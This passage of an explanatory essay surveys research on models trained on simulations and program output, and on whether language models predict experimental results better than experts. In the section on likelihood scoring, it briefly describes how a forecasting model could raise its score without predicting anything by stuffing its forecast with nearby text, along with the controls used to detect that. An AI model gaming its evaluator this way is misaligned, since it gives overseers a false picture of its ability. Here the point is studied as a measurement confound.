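Ansari and colleagues came closest to comparing Chronos-2 with human experts when they tested it on forecasting respiratory infections. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control combines forecasts from independent teams of modellers into one, which is usually hard to beat because the teams' errors partly cancel out. Over 67 forecasting dates from October 2024 to January 2026, in up to 31 countries, Chronos-2 was about as accurate as the combined forecast one week ahead and more accurate at longer range. It used only past case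 numbers and had no information about how the viruses spread.

On this one task, a general forecasting model did better than the combined forecast of experts with tools. The experts used their own models, so the comparison doesn't measure anyone's unaided judgement. Ansari and colleagues also made their forecasts for past dates, while the modelling teams' forecasts were meant to guide decisions at the time. If health authorities later corrected their case counts and Chronos-2 received the corrected figures, it had slightly better information than the teams did.

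## What do models learn from physical simulations?

The rules in a physical simulator are meant to describe nature, unlike the randomly drawn rules that generate TabPFN's training tables. The simulator's output therefore concerns real things, such as the energy of a crystal or the flow of water around a post. But a simulator can be inaccurate, and a model trained on its output may learn the same errors. A model may also learn to predict the output very well without learning the laws that produced it.

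### Crystals written as text

Crystals suit a language model because a short text can describe one completely. A crystal is a small box of atoms, called the unit cell, repeated in every direction. The description needs only the lengths of the box's three sides, the three angles between them, and the element and position of each atom inside. Caesium chloride, for example, has a cubic cell with a caesium atom at the corner and a chlorine atom in the middle. Its text is roughly "4.1 4.1 4.1", "90 90 90", "Cs", "0.00 0.00 0.00", "Cl" and "0.50 0.50 0.50", each on its own line. The lengths are in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), and the positions are fractions of the side lengths. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Generate Stable Inorganic Materials as Text*, Gruver, Sriram and colleagues (2024) used this format to train language models to propose new crystals.

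Anyone can write such a list of numbers, but most describe crystals that would fall apart. A crystal's stability depends on its energy, which researchers usually estimate with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way of solving the equations of quantum mechanics. One calculation often takes hours. The time often grows with the cube of the system's size, so a cell twice as large takes about eight times as long.

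Researchers judge a crystal's stability by comparing its energy with that of the other substances the same atoms could form. If a crystal has an energy of −1.00 electronvolts per atom and the lowest-energy alternative known has −1.04, the crystal is 0.04 above the minimum. Crystals below the known minimum count as stable. Those less than 0.1 above it are often metastable, meaning they could turn into something else but may last long enough to be useful. Diamond, for example, is metastable because graphite has a lower energy.

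Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama 2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,231 stable crystals from the Materials Project, a public database of materials with energies calculated by DFT. They left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained only added parameters, about 0.05 percent of the total. The smallest model had 3.5 million of these, fewer than the number of parameters in CDVAE, the specialised crystal generator they used for comparison.

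Each model then wrote 10,000 crystals. The figures below are for a temperature of 0.7:

| Model | Predicted to be at least metastable (%) | Also found stable by DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CDVAE | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 35.0 | 6.2 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 38.0 | 14.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 49.8 | 10.6 |

M3GNet, a neural network trained on DFT energies from the Materials Project, made the predictions in the first column, and DFT then checked the crystals that passed. Nobody made the crystals in a laboratory, and no chemists proposed crystals for comparison. The result therefore shows that a language model can learn to propose crystals that pass the DFT check more often than a specialised generator's do. If DFT is wrong about some class of materials, the training data and the test contain the same error, so the table can't reveal it.

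The models don't seem to have learned to calculate energies themselves. Gruver and colleagues also trained models on a larger collection of crystals, with properties written into the prompt so that a user could request a particular formula, symmetry or stability. The models usually produced the right formula, and they produced the right symmetry group, out of 230 possible groups, 24 percent of the time. They had the most trouble with requests for a stable or an unstable crystal, which the researchers think is because nearly all the training examples were stable. A model that could estimate energies should be able to meet these requests easily, so these models had probably learned what stable crystals tend to look like.

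The model's proposals are still useful if a program checks them, as with the candidate Lyapunov functions. The largest model generated about 8,800 crystals an hour on a single graphics processor, while checking one by DFT can take hours. Gruver and colleagues also tested a common way of looking for new materials, which is to swap one element in a known crystal for another of similar size. The largest model's swaps led to stable crystals more often than random swaps did.

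Pretraining on ordinary text seems to have helped. When the researchers replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and trained the same small set of added parameters, the loss after one pass through the data was 0.78, compared with 0.39 for the pretrained model. This comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the random weights stayed fixed, and a network trained from scratch could have adjusted them. But the researchers also trained GPT-2 from scratch, and its loss was still 0.74 after five passes, though it is a much smaller network than the Llama models.

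The language models also had to learn some geometry that specialised generators have built in. Shifting every atom in a crystal by the same amount gives the same crystal, but it changes nearly every number in the text. Gruver and colleagues added randomly shifted copies to the training data, then measured how much a shift changed the probability a model assigned to the text. Larger models were affected less, so they had learned more of the symmetry. They still made mistakes that a specialised generator couldn't make, such as inventing elements. One crystal contained "Ln", which chemists use as shorthand for any lanthanide, and another contained "Gro", which doesn't exist. Software can easily prevent this by allowing only real element symbols.

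Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the share of the largest model's proposed crystals that were metastable from 35.4 to 49.8 percent. But the proposals became less varied and resembled fewer of the known crystals.

### Simulated flows and measured flows

Koehler and Thuerey judged their networks against a more accurate solver, not against measurements. How well a network trained on simulations performs on measurements matters more in practice.

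*RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 736 recordings of five physical systems, some measured in experiments and others simulated. In four of the systems, water flowed past a solid object in a tunnel. The researchers scattered glass beads a hundredth of a millimetre across in the water, lit them with a laser and calculated the water's velocity from high-speed images. The fifth was a burning mixture of ammonia, methane and air, and they recorded the light from its flame. They also simulated each system with the same settings as in the experiments.

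The networks had to predict how each flow would continue. Hu and colleagues trained them on simulations, on measurements, or on simulations followed by measurements, and always tested them on measurements. The table gives the average error of ten networks as a percentage of the size of the true values:

| Flow | Simulations only | Measurements only | Simulations, then measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
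| Past a fixed cylinder | 23.6 | 11.1 | 10.0 |
| Past a cylinder moved by a motor | 19.5 | 9.1 | 8.8 |
| Past a cylinder that vibrates in the flow | 24.3 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| Past a foil (a wing shape) | 5.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

Networks trained on simulations had about twice the error of those trained on measurements, even though Hu and colleagues had added noise to the simulations to make them more realistic. Training on measurements instead reduced the error by 9 to 79 percent, depending on the network and the flow. Flames were much harder to predict. U-Net, a network design common in image processing, had an error of 73 percent after training on simulated flames and 55 percent after training on real ones.

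Some of this difference may come from the instruments rather than the water. A camera blurs and distorts its images of a flow, and a network trained on measurements can learn to predict those distortions. The test recordings contain the same distortions, so the network can have an advantage without learning better physics. Simulators also have real faults, which Hu and colleagues attribute to simplified physics and to dividing space and time into finite steps.

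Training on simulations first still helped. In the four water flows, it reduced the average error by 4 to 18 percent compared with training on measurements alone. The networks, none of which was a language model, also learned faster from the measurements. On the foil, for example, they matched the best result without simulations in a little over half as many training steps on average. A few networks got slightly worse, although Hu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. Simulations seem most valuable when measurements are scarce, because a simulator can cover many more conditions than a water tunnel, and a smaller number of measurements can then correct its errors.

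### Weather data already contain the correction

Meteorologists combine simulation and measurement to reconstruct past weather over the whole globe. To make this reconstruction, called a reanalysis, a physical model predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, software corrects the prediction with observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites, and the model continues from the corrected state. Networks are then trained on the reanalysis.

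Suppose the model predicts 14 °C at some place with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer there reads 11 °C with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by one over its squared error:

(14/4 + 11/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 11.6 °C

The typical error of this estimate is about 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than the error of either the model or the thermometer.

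Neural weather forecasters learn from decades of reanalysis to predict each state of the atmosphere from the states before it, and they now match or beat the physical models on many measures. They could hardly have done so by training on simulations alone. If a physical model warms a region by one degree too much every day, a network trained on its forecasts will learn to do the same. In a reanalysis, observations repeatedly correct the model's temperature, so the network learns something closer to how the real atmosphere changes. The correction is weaker where observations are sparse, such as over remote oceans, so the reanalysis keeps more of the physical model's errors there.

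These forecasters process maps of numbers and aren't language models. They usually start from a state of the atmosphere that a physical model helped to estimate. But they show that a network can surpass a simulator if its data include enough information from outside the simulator. A language model could do the same by learning from text in which people report where a simulation disagreed with an experiment.

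### Predicting planets without learning gravity

A network can also predict a simulator's output accurately without having learned the simulator's laws. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to other problems. The force between a sun of mass M and a planet of mass m at a distance r is

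F = G · M · m / r²

where G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns this law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters from scratch to predict the next position. It predicted the paths of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. Its mean squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than that of predicting that the planet would not move.

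To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a small number of examples should have been enough for it to predict the remaining forces correctly, but its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on about 9,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its predictions on others. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), where m₁ is one of the two masses, so the predicted force didn't depend on distance.

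The search itself worked, recovering Newton's law for all five samples when the researchers applied it to a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The test could still have been unfair, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun is almost the same whatever the planet's mass. The path therefore doesn't reveal the mass, which is needed to calculate the force. To address this, the researchers gave the network two correct forces from each test system in the experiment that produced the formulas. The masses don't change along an orbit, so one known force is enough to work out all the others from the distances.

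Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks. They found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves, but they tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, a network often produced one with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. It had lost some information about the board that it didn't need to predict the next token.

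Incomplete knowledge of this kind can still be useful. After pretraining on Othello games, a transformer learned to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75.4 percent without pretraining. Training on a program's output can also produce more than surface patterns, as in the chess networks that look a few moves ahead in some positions. What a network learns seems to depend on what the prediction requires, and a network can predict an orbit without learning the force that produces it.

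### Ellipses or forces?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transformer's failure partly to the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts training as an unrelated symbol, so the network has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa and colleagues had released had learned this only roughly. Without a planet's exact position, the network can't compute the planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to compute the force.

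In small experiments with waves, they measured how much data a network needs to learn the order of the bins. They scored how well the order could be read from the network's token representations, with 1 as a perfect score. The shortfall from 1 was roughly

0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to do equally well. Using fewer bins therefore helps, but it also makes the positions less precise.

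Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. At first this made long predictions worse, because small errors accumulated until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used tokens.

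Even this network didn't represent forces precisely when it was given the last 100 positions. A simple formula applied to its internal activations reproduced the force with a score of only about 0.9, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.998 for the shape of the planet's ellipse. When the network was given only the last two positions, the score was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

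Two positions are enough because Newton's laws need nothing more. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t, and Δt is the interval between positions, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to work out a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. One that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

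The network that used ellipses made better predictions. Fitting a curve through many points averages out their errors, while a calculation from two points is sensitive to an error in either. Training to reduce prediction error therefore favoured Kepler's method over Newton's. This seriously weakens the hope that a model will discover laws simply because its loss keeps falling. The researchers got a precise representation of force only by withholding information that would have improved the predictions.

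Failing to learn the law of gravity is less of a problem for narrow skill. Someone who wants to know where a planet will be next month needs only the ellipse. The law becomes important when the situation changes, for example when a spacecraft fires its engine. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that had learned forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations. They didn't repeat the fine-tuning test of Vafa and colleagues. They showed that the force can be read from the network, but not that the network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

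Another option is to build more physics into the network. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a network trained on orbits. The network's design already included Newton's laws of motion, so it had much less to learn.

### Asking a general model for the numbers

General language models don't have to discover Newton's law of gravitation, because it appears in many of the textbooks they were trained on, but they may still fail to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a list of 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the others. The prompt described the planet and its sun but called the forces only "outcomes".

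Someone who recognised the numbers as forces could have solved the problem with simple arithmetic. In the example the researchers print, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵. The sun is at (0, 0), so the squared distance is about 728. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 657, so the force there must be 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ · 728/657, or about 3.22 × 10⁻⁵.

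Most of the models' answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better, but the results suggest that a model can learn a law from text and still not recognise when it applies.

In *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) ran a laboratory experiment on a short circuit protected by diodes, components that start to conduct strongly above a certain voltage. They asked a language model to write a script that would generate measurements of the circuit. They first gave the model only basic information, then the full experimental procedure.

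In the generated data, voltage, current and resistance agreed to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is at the level of a computer's rounding errors. In the real measurements, they agreed to within about 0.006 ohms. The script had probably calculated one quantity from the other two, whereas real instruments measure voltage and current separately, each with its own noise. With the full procedure, all the generated voltages were below 0.3 volts, so the data missed the range in which the diodes change the circuit's behaviour. Data that the model wrote directly, without a script, also had unrealistic statistics.

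The study is weak evidence for its conclusion that language models can't generate valid data outside their training distribution. It is a preprint about one circuit, and it mainly compares the data with a "Modified Ohm's Law" that isn't accepted physics. The most striking error it reports also looks like a shortcut in a script, which a user could probably fix by asking for separate noise in each measurement. The study does show that numbers can fit a familiar equation and still look nothing like the output of a real instrument.

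## Can language models predict experimental results better than experts?

The person writing a scientific paper doesn't choose its results. Instruments supply the measurements and a statistical program uses them to estimate an effect, so a table of coefficients is machine output, although the paper as a whole isn't. Yudkowsky used results sections as an example of text that is harder to predict than to write. Predicting them is also one of the few tasks on which researchers have compared experts with ordinarily pretrained language models.

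### Real abstracts and altered ones

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a test called BrainBench, in which the test-taker sees two versions of an abstract and picks the real one. Neuroscientists took 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023 and wrote a second version of each, changing the result but not the background or methods. They might replace "increases" with "decreases", or swap the roles of two brain regions. They also had to change any later sentence that would have given the answer away.

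Luo and colleagues calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice. The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent correct, compared with 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscientists and 50 percent for guessing. The human average rose to 66.2 percent when only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on the question were counted. Every model beat the human average, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones.

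Doctoral students and people at earlier career stages gave 40 percent of the neuroscientists' answers, and academic staff gave a quarter. Each person judged only about six pairs, too few to identify the best forecasters. The result therefore shows that models beat typical researchers, which is a weaker claim than "superhuman" usually implies.

The models are also old. The scoring method requires the probability of every token, so Luo and colleagues used models with public weights, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Outsiders can't apply it to a current model whose developer keeps those probabilities private. They could ask such a model to state its choice in words, but that would be a different test and probably a harder one. Versions trained for conversation did worse than the pretrained models even when scored by perplexity.

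### Leaks and hints in BrainBench

A model could do well on BrainBench by remembering the real abstract, perhaps from a preprint. Luo and colleagues looked for memorised text by comparing a model's perplexity on a passage with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. If a passage is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The BrainBench abstracts didn't show this pattern, though the Gettysburg Address did. This check is weak because scientific articles known to be in some models' training data mostly didn't show the pattern either.

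Two other checks are more convincing evidence that leaked results aren't the main explanation. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones had more time to leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on published neuroscience articles, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench papers, and it still beat the human experts.

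The editing could also have left traces in the wording. But the models did much worse when they received only the sentences containing the altered passages, so those sentences alone don't reveal the answer. The models also did worse when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, which means they must have been using details of the particular study.

Neither check rules out hints in the rest of the abstract. Authors normally write the background after they know the result, and they may choose an opening that leads up to it. The two versions are identical up to the first change, so the difference in perplexity comes from the altered words and everything after them. A model can therefore also pick the right version because the conclusion fits the real result better, even if it couldn't have predicted that result from the methods. People read the same abstracts,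 so the comparison is fair, but the task is partly to judge whether a finished text fits together.

Models trained on reversed text do well on BrainBench too, according to *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024). This is less strange than it sounds. By the rules of probability,

P(methods) · P(results | methods) = P(results) · P(methods | results)

so a perfect predictor gives the whole abstract the same probability in either direction. Knowing which methods and results tend to occur together is enough, and the model never has to reason from an experiment to its outcome.

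GPT-4 wrote another 100 altered abstracts. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* notes that models still clearly outperformed people on these, but by a smaller margin, so the size of their lead depends partly on who alters the abstracts.

### Which of two ideas will work?

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by removing the results from the text. Each question gives a research goal and separate summaries of two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The task is to predict which method did better on most of the benchmarks in the paper that compared them. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended.

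GPT-4.1 got only 51.9 percent right, even with a program that searched for relevant earlier papers. After fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs, the system got 77 percent. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders, and marked a model wrong if its answers disagreed. A model that guessed independently each time would score 25 percent, so their description of the untuned models as no better than random guessing is a little harsh.

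Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs in their own areas. Five people voted on each pair, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. The vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 percent, and the fine-tuned system was right for 29, or 64.4 percent. The sample is small, though Wen and colleagues call the margin large. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 of 45 right about 4 percent of the time. Counting only the best researcher on each topic gives 27 correct pairs, but this overstates the researchers' accuracy because their answers to the same questions determined who was best.

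Most papers compare a new method with older ones, and authors are more likely to publish when the new one wins. A model could exploit this by picking whichever method looks newer. But the system's accuracy was nearly the same whether the newer method won or lost. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing method didn't mislead it either.

Wen and colleagues then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as a preference for more mathematical methods, and tested the system for 289 of them. Its accuracy averaged 81.3 percent on pairs where a shortcut would help and 68.5 percent on pairs where it would mislead. The system therefore relies somewhat on such shortcuts, but they can't account for most of its success. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out every shortcut.

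A smaller test used 33 pairs of methods, each including an unpublished idea that researchers had tried for another study. The system got 21 right, or 63.6 percent. No model could have read these results, but random guessing would score at least as well about 8 percent of the time. Also, if the new ideas lost to the existing method in 21 of the 33 pairs, always choosing the existing method would have scored the same.

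Pretraining alone evidently didn't give GPT-4.1 a usable form of this skill. Fine-tuning brought it out using only the names of the winners, and training the model to write out its reasoning first didn't help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes fine-tuning much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, on comparisons from public leaderboards.

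### Simulated survey respondents

In the social sciences, a model can simulate an experiment's participants instead of predicting the result directly. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some people read a message before answering a question, others answer without reading it, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 the material from each experiment and profiles of invented participants, including their age, education and political party, and asked it to answer as those participants would.

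The correlation between GPT-4's predicted effects and the measured effects was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4 was at least as accurate as human forecasters. It also remained accurate for unpublished experiments, which could not have been in its training data, so memorised results don't explain its accuracy.

Predictions can correlate perfectly with the true effects and still be the wrong size, as when a model predicts 2, 4 and 6 points for effects of 1, 2 and 3. GPT-4 made roughly this error. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz about the version of the study that *Nature* published in July 2026, reports that the model overestimated effects about twofold, as human forecasters also did. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies that included field experiments, which measure what people do in ordinary life.

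*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. But the experiments came from well-known economics publications, so a model's training data may have included the outcomes.

In the clearest comparison with experts in this field, GPT-4 predicted results about as well as the experts did. For *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (2024), Lippert, Dreber and colleagues asked GPT-4 and 119 experts to forecast the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' combined forecasts and 0.07 for forecasts from the older GPT-3.5.

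### Shortcuts that look like foresight

Ranard (2026), in *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on the endings of equations. He cut 1,363 equations from 138 recent papers in physics and mathematics. A model read the preceding text and the start of the equation, then wrote a forecast of the rest. A second language model, the scorer, measured how much this forecast helped to predict the true ending:

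lift = (1/T) · [log p(Y | X, Z) − log p(Y | X)]

Here Y is the true ending, T is its length in tokens, X is the text given to the scorer and Z is the forecast. If a forecast raises the probability of every token from 0.2 to 0.6, the lift is log 3, or about 1.1. Equations can be written in many equivalent ways, so Ranard limited the penalty for any single token. Otherwise a forecast of B + A could get a very low score when the paper has A + B.

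A model can raise this score without predicting anything, for example by filling its forecast with nearby text from the paper or with notation that prepares the scorer for the right kind of formula. Ranard's basic control therefore gave the scorer more of the preceding text, about as much as the forecast could contain. All the models' forecasts beat this control. For a stricter control, he fine-tuned the scorer on other papers to predict equation endings from context alone, so that it had already learned most of what such preparation could add. GPT-5.5's forecasts still helped more than this training did. Those of the smaller GPT-5.4 nano didn't, so most of their benefit may not have come from prediction.

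GPT-5.5 can therefore predict something about the hidden equations, and its predictions improved the more it reasoned first. This makes sense for equations, because the earlier text often determines what must follow. It is less clear that reasoning helps predict experimental results, since Luo and colleagues suspected that neuroscience results depend on many weak signals rather than a chain of deductions. Ranard's test also had no human participants or experimental results, so it can't show whether current models have increased their lead over experts.

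### Reading more, or averaging better?

A model may beat experts because it was trained on far more text than they have read. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience articles, which would take a person over 20 years to read at eight hours a day. But the fine-tuning raised its BrainBench score by only 3 percent, so the model had most of its ability before the fine-tuning.

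The other likely explanation is that the model averages over a noisy literature. This is a form of the denoising that lets chess models outplay the weak players they learned from. Individual studies are often wrong, and a researcher may give too much weight to the few they remember. In BrainBench, the neuroscientists answer alone, while the models have pooled many papers. If five neuroscientists voted on each pair, each with a 63.4 percent chance of being right and making independent errors, the majority would be right about 74 percent of the time, which would close more than half of the gap with the models. The near tie between GPT-4 and the combined forecasts of 119 experts also fits this explanation.

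Voting didn't help in the study by Wen and colleagues, where the experts often shared the mistake of preferring a mathematically complex method that didn't work. None of these controls separates the effect of averaging from the effect of wider reading. Researchers could do that by training similar models on different amounts of the literature and measuring how quickly their forecasts improve.

Human judgement also affects which results are available to predict. Suppose 20 teams test a drug that does nothing, one team finds an effect by chance, and only that team publishes. A model that predicts an effect will match the paper even though the drug doesn't work. BrainBench can't distinguish predicting published findings from predicting true ones, because all its abstracts come from a journal. The survey experiments are better evidence, since researchers had registered their plans in advance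 and some results were unpublished. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist quoted by taz, fears that simulated results could become data for further simulations, which would weaken their link to real measurements.

These studies are good evidence that language models are not strictly limited to human skill, because models trained largely on papers that people wrote can predict some results better than typical researchers. The studies only indirectly support the claim that models can surpass people by learning from the output of programs. Stockfish already has the skill that a network learns from it, but a statistical program can calculate an effect only once it has the data. No program in the corpus could already forecast results, so the models must have learned to do so from patterns across many papers.

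## Does training on program output help outside its own domain?

Language models can also benefit from the output of programs that have no skill worth copying, such as a short program that prints endless sequences of balanced brackets. Such sequences are called procedural data and have no meaning in human language. Researchers train a network to continue them, then train it on ordinary text and measure whether it learns the text faster. Predicting the sequences may teach the network general operations, such as keeping track of earlier symbols, that also help with text.

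### Brackets, sorting and automata

Jiang and colleagues tried ten kinds of procedural data in *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). In seven of them, the network receives a short input and predicts an output:

| Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Reversing | 1 2 3 | 3 2 1 |
| Sorting | 3 1 2 | 1 2 3 |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 | 1 2 |
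| Merging two lists | 1 2 and 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| Deleting a symbol | 1 2 3, delete 2 | 1 3 |
| Tracking a stack | add 1, 2 and 3, then remove the top item | 2 1 |

Two more kinds use brackets. In nested sequences, such as ([]), each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. In crossing sequences, such as ([)], every bracket has a partner, but brackets can close in any order. The last kind comes from a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule Jiang and colleagues used, 00010 becomes 00110 and then 01110, if the cells beyond the edges are 0.

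In one experiment, researchers first trained tiny two-layer networks on one kind of data, then on a separate task. In the recall task, a network reads 30 markers, each followed by a value, and must then give the value for one of the markers. Networks trained only on this task averaged 11.3 percent, while those that had first learned nested brackets of four types averaged 98.3 percent.

Training on sequences of crossing brackets of four types didn't help, and recall was 7.3 percent. This may be because a network only has to count the open brackets of each type in a crossing sequence, whereas in a nested sequence it has to look back to find which bracket to close.

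Training on the same nested brackets lowered accuracy at sorting from 82.7 to 56.3 percent, and at adding numbers written backwards from 76.4 to 35.7 percent. Training on the cellular automaton raised accuracy at backwards addition to 91.1 percent but did not improve recall. Each kind of data therefore seems to teach particular operations, which can interfere with tasks that need different ones.

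Recall depended on the order of the symbols, and fell back to 10.3 percent when Jiang and colleagues shuffled them within each bracket sequence. They also shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which kept the values but destroyed their arrangement. This removed nearly all the benefit on every task except sorting, so the earlier training had done more than give the weights a convenient size.

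### Less text for the same loss

The effect on ordinary data is smaller but has more practical value. Jiang and colleagues trained small models on 655 million tokens of web text, 1 billion tokens of code or 1.6 billion tokens of mathematics problems. Training first on 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the total, lowered the final loss on all three.

The researchers then reduced the ordinary data until the loss matched that of a model trained without procedural data. They needed 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code and 86 percent of the mathematics, although the mathematics result required 10.4 million procedural tokens. On web text, each procedural token replaced about 140 ordinary ones.

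The largest models, with 1.3 billion parameters, matched the original loss using 66 percent of the web text and 75 percent of the code. They trained on more procedural data, 82 million tokens, which equals about 1.2 percent of the web text.

A thousandth of the data can make a difference here because the network trains on procedural data alone at first, and it can later forget the sequences as long as it keeps the operations. In the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues, by contrast, a model learned almost nothing from a fifth of the corpus.

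Improvements on other tests were modest. Accuracy on a set of elementary science questions rose from 37.3 to 38.2 percent. On a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, it rose from 27.6 to 28.3 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent. These models were trained on far less text than current commercial ones, and the benefit could shrink after training on trillions of tokens.

### Which sequences help?

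In *Injecting structural hints* (2023), Papadimitriou and Jurafsky trained networks on artificial languages before training them on English, Japanese or Basque. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues tried to predict which artificial languages would help. They proposed that the language should have a hierarchy, with some parts enclosed in others like clauses in a sentence, and that a transformer should be able to learn its rule in a way that still works on longer sequences than it was trained on.

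Crossing brackets meet both conditions, according to the theory the researchers used. Training on them lowered the loss on web text the most, followed by nested brackets with many types. A language in which the second half of each string copies the first has no hierarchy, and it didn't lower the loss after any amount of training, while random strings raised it.

In one test, a 1-billion-parameter model that started with about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to match one trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. Training on brackets beyond a certain amount, which differed between languages, made the model worse at ordinary text.

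Cellular automata let researchers vary the difficulty more finely. There are 256 rules of the simple kind described above, because each rule gives a 0 or a 1 for each of eight possible neighbourhoods. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained a separate network on each of many rules. They then froze each network, trained only new input and output layers, and tested it on pattern puzzles and on predicting the moves of strong human chess players.

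Networks trained on the output of complex rules generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted more chess moves correctly. Rules that soon settled into a uniform or repeating pattern were less useful, and so were some of the most chaotic ones. The best training data was hard to predict but not random. The chess test measured agreement with human moves, so it doesn't show how well these networks would play.

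*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a more varied kind of automaton. Each sequence shows a grid of cells changing under a different rule, which is a small neural network with random weights. The model has to work out the rule from the sequence, much as TabPFN does with the pattern in each new table.

Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these automata sequences before training them on text, code or mathematics. The largest model's perplexity on web text was about 6 percent lower than without the first step. In another comparison, the sequences helped more than 1.6 billion tokens of extra ordinary text did, even though the text was nearly ten times as much data. They also helped more than nested brackets did.

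Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how far a compression program could shrink the sequences. Sequences that stayed above half their original size were best for web text, while those that shrank to between 30 and 40 percent were best for code. Code shrinks to about 32 percent and web text to between 60 and 70 percent, so choosing sequences about as complex as the target data may be a useful rule of thumb.

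### Random programs as practice

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to prepare a network for any kind of sequence by training it on the output of random programs. In theory, the ideal general predictor combines the predictions of every program that could have printed the data so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. After 0101010101, a short program that keeps repeating 01 therefore counts for much more than a long one that prints these ten digits and then something else. No computer can run this method exactly, but a network trained on the output of random programs may approximate it.

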